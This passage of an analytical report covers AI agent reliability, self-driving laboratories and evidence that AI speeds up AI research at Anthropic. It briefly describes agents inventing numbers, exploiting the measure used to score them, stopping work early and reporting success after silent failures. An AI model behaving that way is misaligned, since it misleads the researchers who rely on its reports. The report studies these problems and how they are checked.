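That is very fast progress on work that AI companies did not design to suit their models. The strict standard also makes 41.3% more impressive than it sounds, since a client might accept slightly worse work for a small fraction of the price. Even so, the best agent falls short on nearly six projects in ten, and a client has to check each result to find out which. Checking an animation takes minutes, but checking a week of measurements can take as long as making them.

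### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that figures like OpenAI's show the best-known charts of AI progress to be badly misleading. He compares two estimates of an 80% horizon. The first is 26.7 hours, for the strongest models on 1 September 2026. Naam extrapolates it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks and that he converts into METR-style horizons. The second, inferred from OpenAI's internal data, is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. Google's data for Gemini 4 Argon give an even shorter one, about nine minutes.

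Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. The 26.7 hours is well beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's version 1.1 tasks, and the 12 minutes is far shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks for which EconoTimes gives success rates. If the typical task lengths in EconoTimes's two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's type of curve to its success rates gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, would give 49 to 72 minutes from the same data.

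Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The METR-type curve is consistent with this. Its 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while its 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. The agents became able to do much longer tasks some of the time, but they did not become much more dependable on short ones.

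In an addendum, Naam takes up three objections. Critics have questioned the choice of index because the ECI wasn't designed to measure time horizons. Extending METR's own trend provides a rough check. If GPT-5's 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from August 2025, it reaches about five hours by September 2026. The 26.7-hour estimate is more than five times as long, so the choice of index could account for a substantial part of the 133-fold gap. Naam finds a similar 111-fold gap using the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, but that number comes from a forecast and can't confirm the benchmark results.

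Anthropic might also be far ahead of its competitors, in which case the 26.7 hours could describe models that OpenAI's researchers were not using. When Naam compares each company's internal results with the horizon extrapolated for its own model, the gap falls to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. A lead for one company therefore explains a factor of about four. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level on the Remote Labor Index, so any such lead doesn't appear in every measure.

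These two replies overlap. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, a 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours for its models. That is not much more than the five hours from METR's trend, so once Naam matches the models, using a different index would make little further difference.

The remaining objection is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to access, or to make an unworkable idea work. Such tasks lower the 80% horizon most. If more than 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could complete 80% of them.

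We don't know what share of OpenAI's internal tasks are impossible, but an audit of a public benchmark gives a rough idea. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. The table shows how the horizons calculated from OpenAI's two bands would change if the same share of its internal tasks were impossible.

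| Horizon on the possible tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, if every task was possible | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 50%, if 30% were impossible | 1 hour 29 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| 80%, if every task was possible | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80%, if 30% were impossible | 25 minutes | 1 hour 18 minutes |

On that assumption, the October horizon at 80% is almost five times longer, and the 33-fold gap for OpenAI shrinks to about sevenfold. The horizon also triples between March and October instead of hardly changing, so this objection could explain much of the gap's size and why it seemed to widen. But the assumption is only illustrative. Delegated work may contain fewer hopeless tasks than a faulty benchmark, and if 10% of tasks were hopeless, the October figure would be just 26 minutes.

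Part of the remaining difference is probably that an hour represents different amounts of work in the two sets of estimates. METR's human times come from people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, its one-hour tasks are harder than METR's. Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark instructions, and Naam wants the charts to reflect that difficulty.

Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unattended. But the 133-fold figure compares different companies' models, and OpenAI's data don't rule out rapid growth in real work. If horizons in real work double every 3.6 months, as they do on benchmarks, real work lags benchmarks by about ten months if the gap is sevenfold and about 18 months if it is 33-fold. Whether horizons in real work grow that fast depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks.

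### What an unattended experiment needs

A week-long experiment requires much more than 80% reliability. On Ord's model, an agent that completes a 40-hour task 95% of the time must have a 50% horizon of about 540 hours, or more than 13 working weeks. A 99% success rate would require a 50% horizon of 69 working weeks.

The kind of failure matters as much as the rate. If a program crashes, the laboratory loses the hours until somebody restarts it. If the agent swaps two chemicals on Monday and doesn't notice, it will choose Tuesday's experiments using false results, and the whole week's work may be worthless. Suppose the agent runs one experiment an hour, or 168 in a week. To have a 95% chance of getting through the week without an unnoticed error, it must average no more than about one such error in 3,300 experiments.

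An agent doesn't have to be that accurate if it checks its work well. One that makes a mistake in 1% of experiments but catches 97% of its mistakes would do equally well. Checks also limit the damage. If the agent runs a reaction with a known result once a day, and this test exposes any fault, an error can spoil at most a day's experiments.

An agent's work needs a check that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the agent. An agent's repeated attempts at a task agree so often that, if it reviews its own work, it will probably miss many of its mistakes. A second instrument, an ordinary program with fixed limits, or a person who looks in once a day is a better safeguard.

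Success rates like OpenAI's give little information about silent errors. The company excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and it could have counted unnoticed mistakes as successes. A laboratory would need to know how often an agent reports success when it has failed. An agent that fails a fifth of the time but stops and reports it may be safer to leave unsupervised for a week than one that fails a twentieth of the time and carries on without reporting it.

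## Can AI systems plan and run laboratory experiments?

AI systems already plan laboratory experiments, and in a few laboratories they also control the machines that carry them out. In a closed-loop experiment, the system forms a hypothesis, has it tested physically and uses the result to choose the next test. King uses the term "self-driving laboratory" for one that repeats this cycle by itself within a set domain. An "AI Scientist", in King's terms, must also form and revise scientific hypotheses.

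### One closed loop, from hypothesis to follow-up

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Its main parts are typical: a planner, a translator that turns plans into machine instructions, robots and instruments, data-analysis software, and a record of what the system has tested and concluded.

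The planner starts from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. One program searches them for patterns, such as a group of mutant strains that tolerate a chemical poorly, and a statistical model links each pattern to the level of an amino acid in the cells. One resulting hypothesis was that extra glutamate would make yeast less resistant to formic acid. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted several versions of an experiment to test this, and a second agent picked the best. A person then checked the plan for safety.

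A third agent turned the plan into a structured file, which software compared with the original hypothesis. If the file failed a check, the agent could rewrite it up to three times. Other programs assigned a mixture to each small well of a plastic plate and set how much of each liquid the pipetting robot should dispense.

The robot filled the plate, and the yeast grew for 20 hours while an instrument tracked the cloudiness of each well, which indicates how many cells it holds. Machines then stopped the cells' chemistry with methanol at −80 °C and extracted the cells' contents. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules largely by their mass, measured the extracts.

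Analysis software discarded outlying readings and compared growth across the wells. Glutamate protected the yeast against formic acid, the opposite of the prediction. Alanine, which served as a control because it had no role in the statistical model, protected the yeast far more, so the effect wasn't specific to glutamate.

The system stored this failed prediction in a database, along with the plan, the data and every exchange with the language model. A further analysis of the measurements ranked the chemicals in the stressed cells by how well they predicted growth, and the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock was aminoadipate. In a second experiment, aminoadipate partly relieved the effect of formic acid.

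The database can also make an experiment unnecessary. The planner produced a hypothesis about proline and formic acid, and the aminoadipate experiment happened to use proline as its control. Those measurements didn't support the hypothesis, so it dropped down the list without the need for another plate.

### From Adam to the chemistry agents of 2023

Ross King, a senior member of the Chalmers group, has worked on robot scientists for more than twenty years. The first, Adam, began work at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains that Adam looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes, which biologists knew yeast must have but could not match to a gene. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and databases of known genes to propose candidates, then tested them in growth experiments. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic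 Biology*, three robotic arms moved materials between its instruments inside a sterile plastic enclosure. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by repeatedly forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments on its own.

King's second robot scientist, Eve, searched for drugs by using earlier results to choose each new batch of compounds to test. It found candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite. Later self-driving laboratories, especially in chemistry and materials science, also use earlier results to choose their next experiments.

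Adam and the original Eve did not use language models, so they could handle only the kinds of questions their builders had encoded. The chemistry agents of 2023 were more flexible. Coscientist searched the web and technical documentation, wrote code and ran reactions on automated equipment. ChemCrow connected a language model to specialist chemistry software.

It was hard to tell when such systems were right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that when ChemCrow's developers had GPT-4 judge its own work, it could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. In 2023, researchers reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified its products correctly.

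### Eve returns to yeast

The Chalmers system is an updated version of Eve that adds language models and automated reasoning. The university announced it in September 2026, three months after the paper appeared. People set the domain and the general form of the hypotheses, in which adding a nutrient changes how well yeast copes with a stress such as a toxic chemical. The software generated 1,933 such hypotheses and, for each amino acid it tested, selected the one with the highest weight.

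The paper reports on nine hypotheses, including the aminoadipate follow-up and the proline hypothesis. In three cases the effect on growth went in the predicted direction and was specific to the nutrient. In three it went the opposite way, and in three there was no clear effect. Each hypothesis also assumed that feeding yeast a nutrient would raise its level inside the cells. The growth prediction and this assumption both held in only one case, in which arginine made caffeine more toxic. Aminoadipate relieved the stress as predicted, but its level in the cells did not rise, so the proposed explanation may be wrong.

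The findings are new but small, and the experimental loop was completed only once. The main effects are unlikely to be due to chance, given the control nutrients and at least ten replicates per condition. A second laboratory would still need to repeat the work, because these checks would not reveal a fault shared by the whole set-up.

The language model's contribution was also modest. The hypotheses came from logic and statistics, and Brunnsåker and colleagues note that conventional rule-based programs could have replaced the language model in some of the other steps. When they tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect. The version of GPT-4o they used dates from August 2024, so these mistakes are poor evidence about current models.

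### Physics agents that chose their own question

In an October 2026 study, *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues tested current models much harder. They gave different models the roles of a research group. GPT-6 acted as principal investigator, Claude Fable 5 ran the instruments, and other agents proposed questions, checked the mathematics and passed documents around. The apparatus held a diamond with millions of defects called nitrogen-vacancy centres. Microwave pulses change each defect's spin, a magnetic property, and the defects glow under a laser with a brightness that depends on their spin.

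People assembled the apparatus, described what it could do and set limits on voltage and power. They also asked the agents to find a theoretical contribution to information science that depended on physics and could be tested on this equipment. The agents chose the question. Over about 30 hours, the agent acting as principal investigator rejected 75 proposals because they were already known, illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. It then accepted a reworked version of an idea it had rejected earlier.

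The defects respond slightly differently to the same pulse, and nobody knows the exact mix of responses in a given diamond. The accepted question is how many calibration settings are needed to predict the average response to every sequence of up to L pulses, if only the phase of each pulse varies.

The agent proved that L² + 1 settings are needed for L pulses, provided that each defect's errors stay the same throughout a sequence. Three pulses therefore need 10 settings, whereas the original proposal had allowed for 91. With fewer settings, two different mixes of defects could give the same results in every calibration but respond differently to an untested sequence. Another agent checked the result on a supercomputer.

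The principal investigator rejected the first experimental design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same results as the new law, so a success would not have supported the law. The second design used ten calibrations to predict four withheld measurements, for which the law and interpolation gave different predictions.

The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, but the agents rejected it because applying the same phase shift to every pulse had changed the signal, which should have stayed the same. The agent running the instruments traced the problem to drift. The signal had risen by 7.6% during the morning and then jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. After two short pilot runs, the agents reorganised the measurements without relaxing the criteria and collected data for six more hours.

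This time every control passed. The key quantity, a combination of the four withheld signals, was 40.0 ± 0.4 in the experiment's units. The law predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation predicted zero.

Rejecting a run that looked like a success takes the kind of judgement that an unattended laboratory needs. But this was one investigation on one apparatus, and the same group of agents confirmed the result. The principal investigator judged the experiment from written reports, while the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument computer. The final reviewers were also AI agents, and they saw only the manuscript. The mathematical proof doesn't depend on any of this, but the experimental result would be more secure if another group repeated it.

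### Thousands of protein mixtures at Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran far more experiments on a much narrower question. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper, a process that makes proteins in a liquid extracted from broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. People chose the goal, which was the lowest cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein.

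GPT-5 proposed plates of mixtures, and software rejected any plate with impossible volumes or missing controls. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory prepared the rest, measured how much protein each mixture made and returned the data. This process ran for six rounds in six months. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures, while OpenAI reports more than 36,000.

The best mixture cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Before GPT-5 saw the record-holders' paper, it had suggested several ingredients that were important in the paper's results, including ribose and potassium phosphate.

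It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA template and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. For the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the record-holders' paper. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The $698 figure also comes from the other group's published results, so a better extract might explain part of the difference.

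Staff also did part of the confirmation by hand, remaking the best mixtures in small tubes. The $422 figure comes from those tubes. The same mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably in large part because the liquid in a tube gets more oxygen.

### Protein designs from a general-purpose model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports laboratory tests of designs for new proteins. GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote code to explore suitable shapes.

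OpenAI and Onava, a protein company, tested 322 protein designs with shapes generated by GPT-6.2, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, 2026). At least one design bound each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate, though the two experiments are only roughly comparable. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and selected which designs to test, so they contributed to the 10.9% too.

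A second round of tests involved redesigning antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 70% bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies, 66% kept their ability to bind. These rates are higher partly because the models were altering proteins that already worked.

The second round was a different task and did not build on failures in the first, so this was not a closed loop. A low hit rate matters less here than it would for an agent working alone overnight, because the laboratory can test hundreds of designs together and keep the 35 that bind. But binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, and each later step needs its own tests.

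### The work people still do

Most of the remaining human work involves materials. At Ginkgo, people prepared the reagents, loaded them and cleared them away. GPT-5 wrote in its first notebook entries that identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40%. Through tests by hand, staff traced the variation to stock solutions that were too concentrated for the dispenser to measure accurately or that formed solid particles. They diluted some solutions and changed the recipes of others, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. They also bought the extra reagents GPT-5 requested, except those that no supplier sold, which included most of the enzymes.

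At Chalmers, people prepared stock solutions, occasionally moved plates between machines and carried files between computers that weren't on the same network. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that better robots and laboratory layouts could remove the need for people to move plates, and that other agents might take over the safety reviews. In Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), King and a colleague say the aim today is to automate routine parts of forming hypotheses and designing experiments. They still expect people to set priorities and interpret the wider context.

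The diamond agents needed less help largely because their experiment used no consumables. The same diamond stayed under the microscope, and software could control nearly everything else. Equally capable agents in a chemistry laboratory would still need help when the solvent ran out.

Agents are also taking over some of the work of setting up equipment. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, report that an agent tuned an uncalibrated magnetic resonance spectrometer until it could measure frequencies to within about 1 Hz. Even so, they want a human researcher to direct the work and take responsibility for the results. They warn that agents invent numbers, exploit the measure used to score them, settle on an explanation too early and often stop before finishing a job.

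### Can anyone check the results?

Autonomous research systems are spreading faster than the means of checking their results. Ding and colleagues examined 24 of them and found that 83% had released their code. Only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method of checking that a finding was new. Nine ran closed loops, but only one had outside validation built into its loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

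Most of those systems do their research entirely on computers. Physical experiments provide a stronger check, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, because a reaction can fail even when a model predicts it will work. But instruments can still give misleading readings, as the drift in the diamond agents' first run shows.

The newest laboratories keep better records than most of the systems in the survey. The Chalmers group has published its code and data, and its database stores the model's prompts and answers. The diamond agents fixed their predictions before analysing the withheld measurements, so they could not adjust the theory to fit. These records help other scientists look for errors.

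### Are current agents built for autonomous discovery?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, think there are more fundamental obstacles than a lack of robots. They accept that agents make good "co-scientists", working with people who keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiment or interpreting the result. The paper dates from May 2026, and five months later the diamond agents did all four jobs, although people had supplied the brief and the equipment.

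One of their concerns is that AI draws science towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. The Ginkgo project fits this concern because its target was a single number. The cheapest mixture did badly in plates, where one that cost $430 per gram produced more than twice as much protein. Smith and colleagues had to weigh that trade-off themselves. The diamond agents chose a question, but their brief ruled out any that their apparatus couldn't test.

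Bisht and colleagues also point out that journals rarely publish failed experiments or the practical knowledge that chemists pick up at the bench, so a model that learns from published papers misses both. GPT-5's reliance on Ginkgo's staff to find the faulty solutions supports this point. But automated laboratories can record their own failures, and the updated Eve already does. Bisht and colleagues cite a system that learned from unpublished failed syntheses and then beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for new syntheses.

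Bisht and colleagues ran their own experiment on how varied models' ideas are. They asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that would extend about 100 published papers. On the materials papers, ten suggestions from one model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten suggestions from ten different models amounted to just 3.6. They suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus.

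The diamond agents had the same problem. Of their first 56 fresh proposals, 52 belonged to a few families of rejected ideas. After the agent acting as manager banned those families, the next nine proposals covered seven new directions. A list of banned ideas is a simple remedy that agents can apply without help. These counts don't show whether the new directions were as varied as a human group's would have been.

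The most serious evidence comes from a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, cited by Bisht and colleagues. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. The choice of model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the software around it explained 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better surrounding software cannot fix the problem, but the same figures suggest that better models might. The diamond study shows that current models can reject their own apparent success, but it doesn't show how often they would.

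*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) is a better measure of how often agents succeed. It addresses another complaint from Bisht and colleagues, that most tests ask for a single prediction instead of a sustained investigation. Agents have to find good candidates and learn enough to rank others they have not measured. They met both standards in 51 of 180 trials, or 28%. Of the 129 failures, 29 missed only the discovery standard, 34 only the learning standard, and 66 both. The trials included some weak models, so the best agents probably succeed more often, but success is still not routine.

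"Not built for autonomous discovery" is therefore too strong in general. It is more convincing for Bisht and colleagues' main example, new materials for solid-state batteries, where making one candidate can take months and experts may disagree about what the measurements mean. The diamond agents, by contrast, could repeat their experiment within days and already had everything they needed.

The table shows scores for the four recent systems on the six dimensions of autonomy. "High" always means more autonomy. The scores are rough judgements, particularly for task length, because nobody has timed human experts on the same projects.

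| Dimension | Updated Eve | Diamond agents | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | GPT-6.2 protein designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Medium: experiments and one follow-up | High: from choosing a question to testing the answer | Medium: six rounds, with staff making changes in between | Low: one batch of designs |
| Reliability | Medium: experiments ran, but a third of growth predictions held | Unknown: one investigation | Medium: staff had to correct the reagents | Low for each design: 10.9% bound |
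| Open-endedness of the task | Low: one form of hypothesis | High: a broad brief | Low: one number to reduce | Low: bind a given target |
| Choice of goal | Medium: software ranked the hypotheses | High: agents chose the question | Low: people chose | Low: targets fixed in advance |
| Physical reach | High: several linked machines, with some transfers by hand | Medium: one instrument and no consumables | High: many linked machines, which people loaded | None: other people and machines did the tests |
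| Freedom from supervision | Medium: a person checked each plan for safety | High: preset limits and a safety agent | Medium: automatic checks, but staff stepped in between rounds | Low: specialised models chose which designs to test |

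## How much of AI research do AI systems already carry out?

At the leading AI companies, agents write much of the code and help run a growing number of experiments, while people still decide what to investigate. This division of labour matters more for the timing of full agency than the similar one in chemistry. Machine-learning experiments run on computers, so an agent can carry them out without stock solutions or a technician to load the plates. Successful AI research also produces better models, which can speed up work in chemistry, robotics and further AI research.

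### One experiment, from proposal to result

In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) had agents propose and run experiments small enough to follow from start to finish. Each agent received a recent paper on language processing and the paper's code. Given one of these papers, several agents proposed testing whether a language model's own prediction errors harm the text it generates more than random errors of the same size.

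The agent first wrote down a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, a threshold, such as a difference of five percentage points, and the probability that the result would pass it. A second agent then wrote the code and ran it on one graphics processor, with a 45-minute limit. Kanke's software deleted the submitted results and repeated the evaluation on a fresh machine, which guards against invented numbers.

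Agents need to do more than check whether a result passes the threshold. Four sets of agents tested the idea about prediction errors. Three had set the threshold at five points and passed it, while the fourth had set it at eight and missed. AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis, so an agent that treated the fourth as a failure would have dropped a promising idea.

A company would follow a promising small test with larger ones. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, point out that before a model's final training run, companies use computing power for experiments at various scales, for generating artificial training data and for models they never release.

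### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

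METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models help to establish the trend. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Including the latest internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

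The estimate still depends on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

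METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had no help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors besides AI helped start it in late 2025.

METR found that AI systems cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". An agent can still speed up progress a great deal by writing in an hour code that would have taken a researcher a day, which lets the researcher test more ideas.

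Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The public evidence for faster progress is fairly good, but the claim that AI caused it rests largely on METR's judgement.

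### Could something else explain the acceleration?

An alternative explanation is that Anthropic's models may have sped up because a training method already in use at OpenAI reached Anthropic later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises this possibility in a post responding to the METR assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models had no such acceleration until late 2025.

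This would also help explain the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Their earlier trend already included OpenAI's faster progress, so there was less room for a further increase. METR partly agrees, since it accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025. It disagrees about why progress has stayed fast since then, and its evidence on that is redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power so that they can test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is research labour by people and AI, and C is the computing power available for research and development (R&D):

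software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles the computing power to match, progress also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If AI and the extra computing power together account for 80% of the acceleration, AI's share would be about 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its computing power, so this remains possible. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution, because Anthropic might not have bought the extra computing power if AI had not made it worthwhile. Forecasters still need to separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power, because a company can copy a good AI model much more easily than it can build another data centre.

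### Anthropic says it has met its own threshold

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company said on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to this.

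The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It explicitly did not rely on what it had observed from current models. In its filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

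There is good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind the improvement is done. Anthropic admits that it has noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But the announcement is a company's forecast and adds little independent evidence to METR's measurement.

The observed acceleration was already close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic put it at less than twofold, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

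### Asking people how much AI helps

Researchers have also tried to measure uplift more directly, meaning the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in much less time than it would take by hand, but the project may hardly need one.

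Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how often people misjudge these gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

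Staff at AI companies report much larger gains. An Anthropic survey found a fourfold productivity increase with Claude Mythos, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises questions about what people were asked and how long they spent answering. METR (2026) had similar concerns about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and framing. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting about a 12-fold uplift from internal models.

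### Trials with and without AI

METR's controlled trials measure how AI changes the time tasks take, rather than relying on people's impressions. Experienced open-source developers list tasks they plan to do, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them were about 40 percentage points too high.

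METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero.

But by then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30–50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

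Timing the work had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Becker and colleagues consider the results a likely lower bound and are redesigning the study. Finding people willing to give up AI for a trial will get harder as it becomes more useful.

The table converts these results to a common scale, on which 1 means no change and 2 means twice the speed or value.

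| Evidence | Period | Uplift (95% interval where available) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, speed | Early 2025 | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Second trial, speed, returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| Second trial, speed, new developers | Late 2025 | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| METR survey, value | Early 2026 | 1.4–2 |
| METR survey, speed | Early 2026 | 3 |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports | Autumn 2026 | About 12 |

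The figures rise down the table partly because models improved and partly because the table switches from measured times to people's own estimates. METR's survey used the same question for each date, so it gives some idea of the trend apart from this change in method. Respondents put the value uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026.

### How can a large uplift only double progress?

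Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considered how much an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic would speed up research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, writing code eight times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the speed. The gain could be larger if extra code can replace some of the other work, for example by testing an idea that would otherwise need long thought.

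Experiments also need computing power, so speeding up researchers does not speed up overall progress by the same factor. In a note METR (2026) published in July, Kwa guesses that researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5 times to make all R&D twice as fast. The formula, which raises labour to the power of 0.55, gives the same result. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

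Cotra gets a higher figure by working backwards from METR's finding that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

The next step is to assume that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold acceleration requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests an uplift of around tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff report, but the match is weak evidence because the calculation attributes nearly all of the acceleration to AI. If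 Tadepalli is right about computing power, the required uplift is much lower.

### Do agents choose good experiments?

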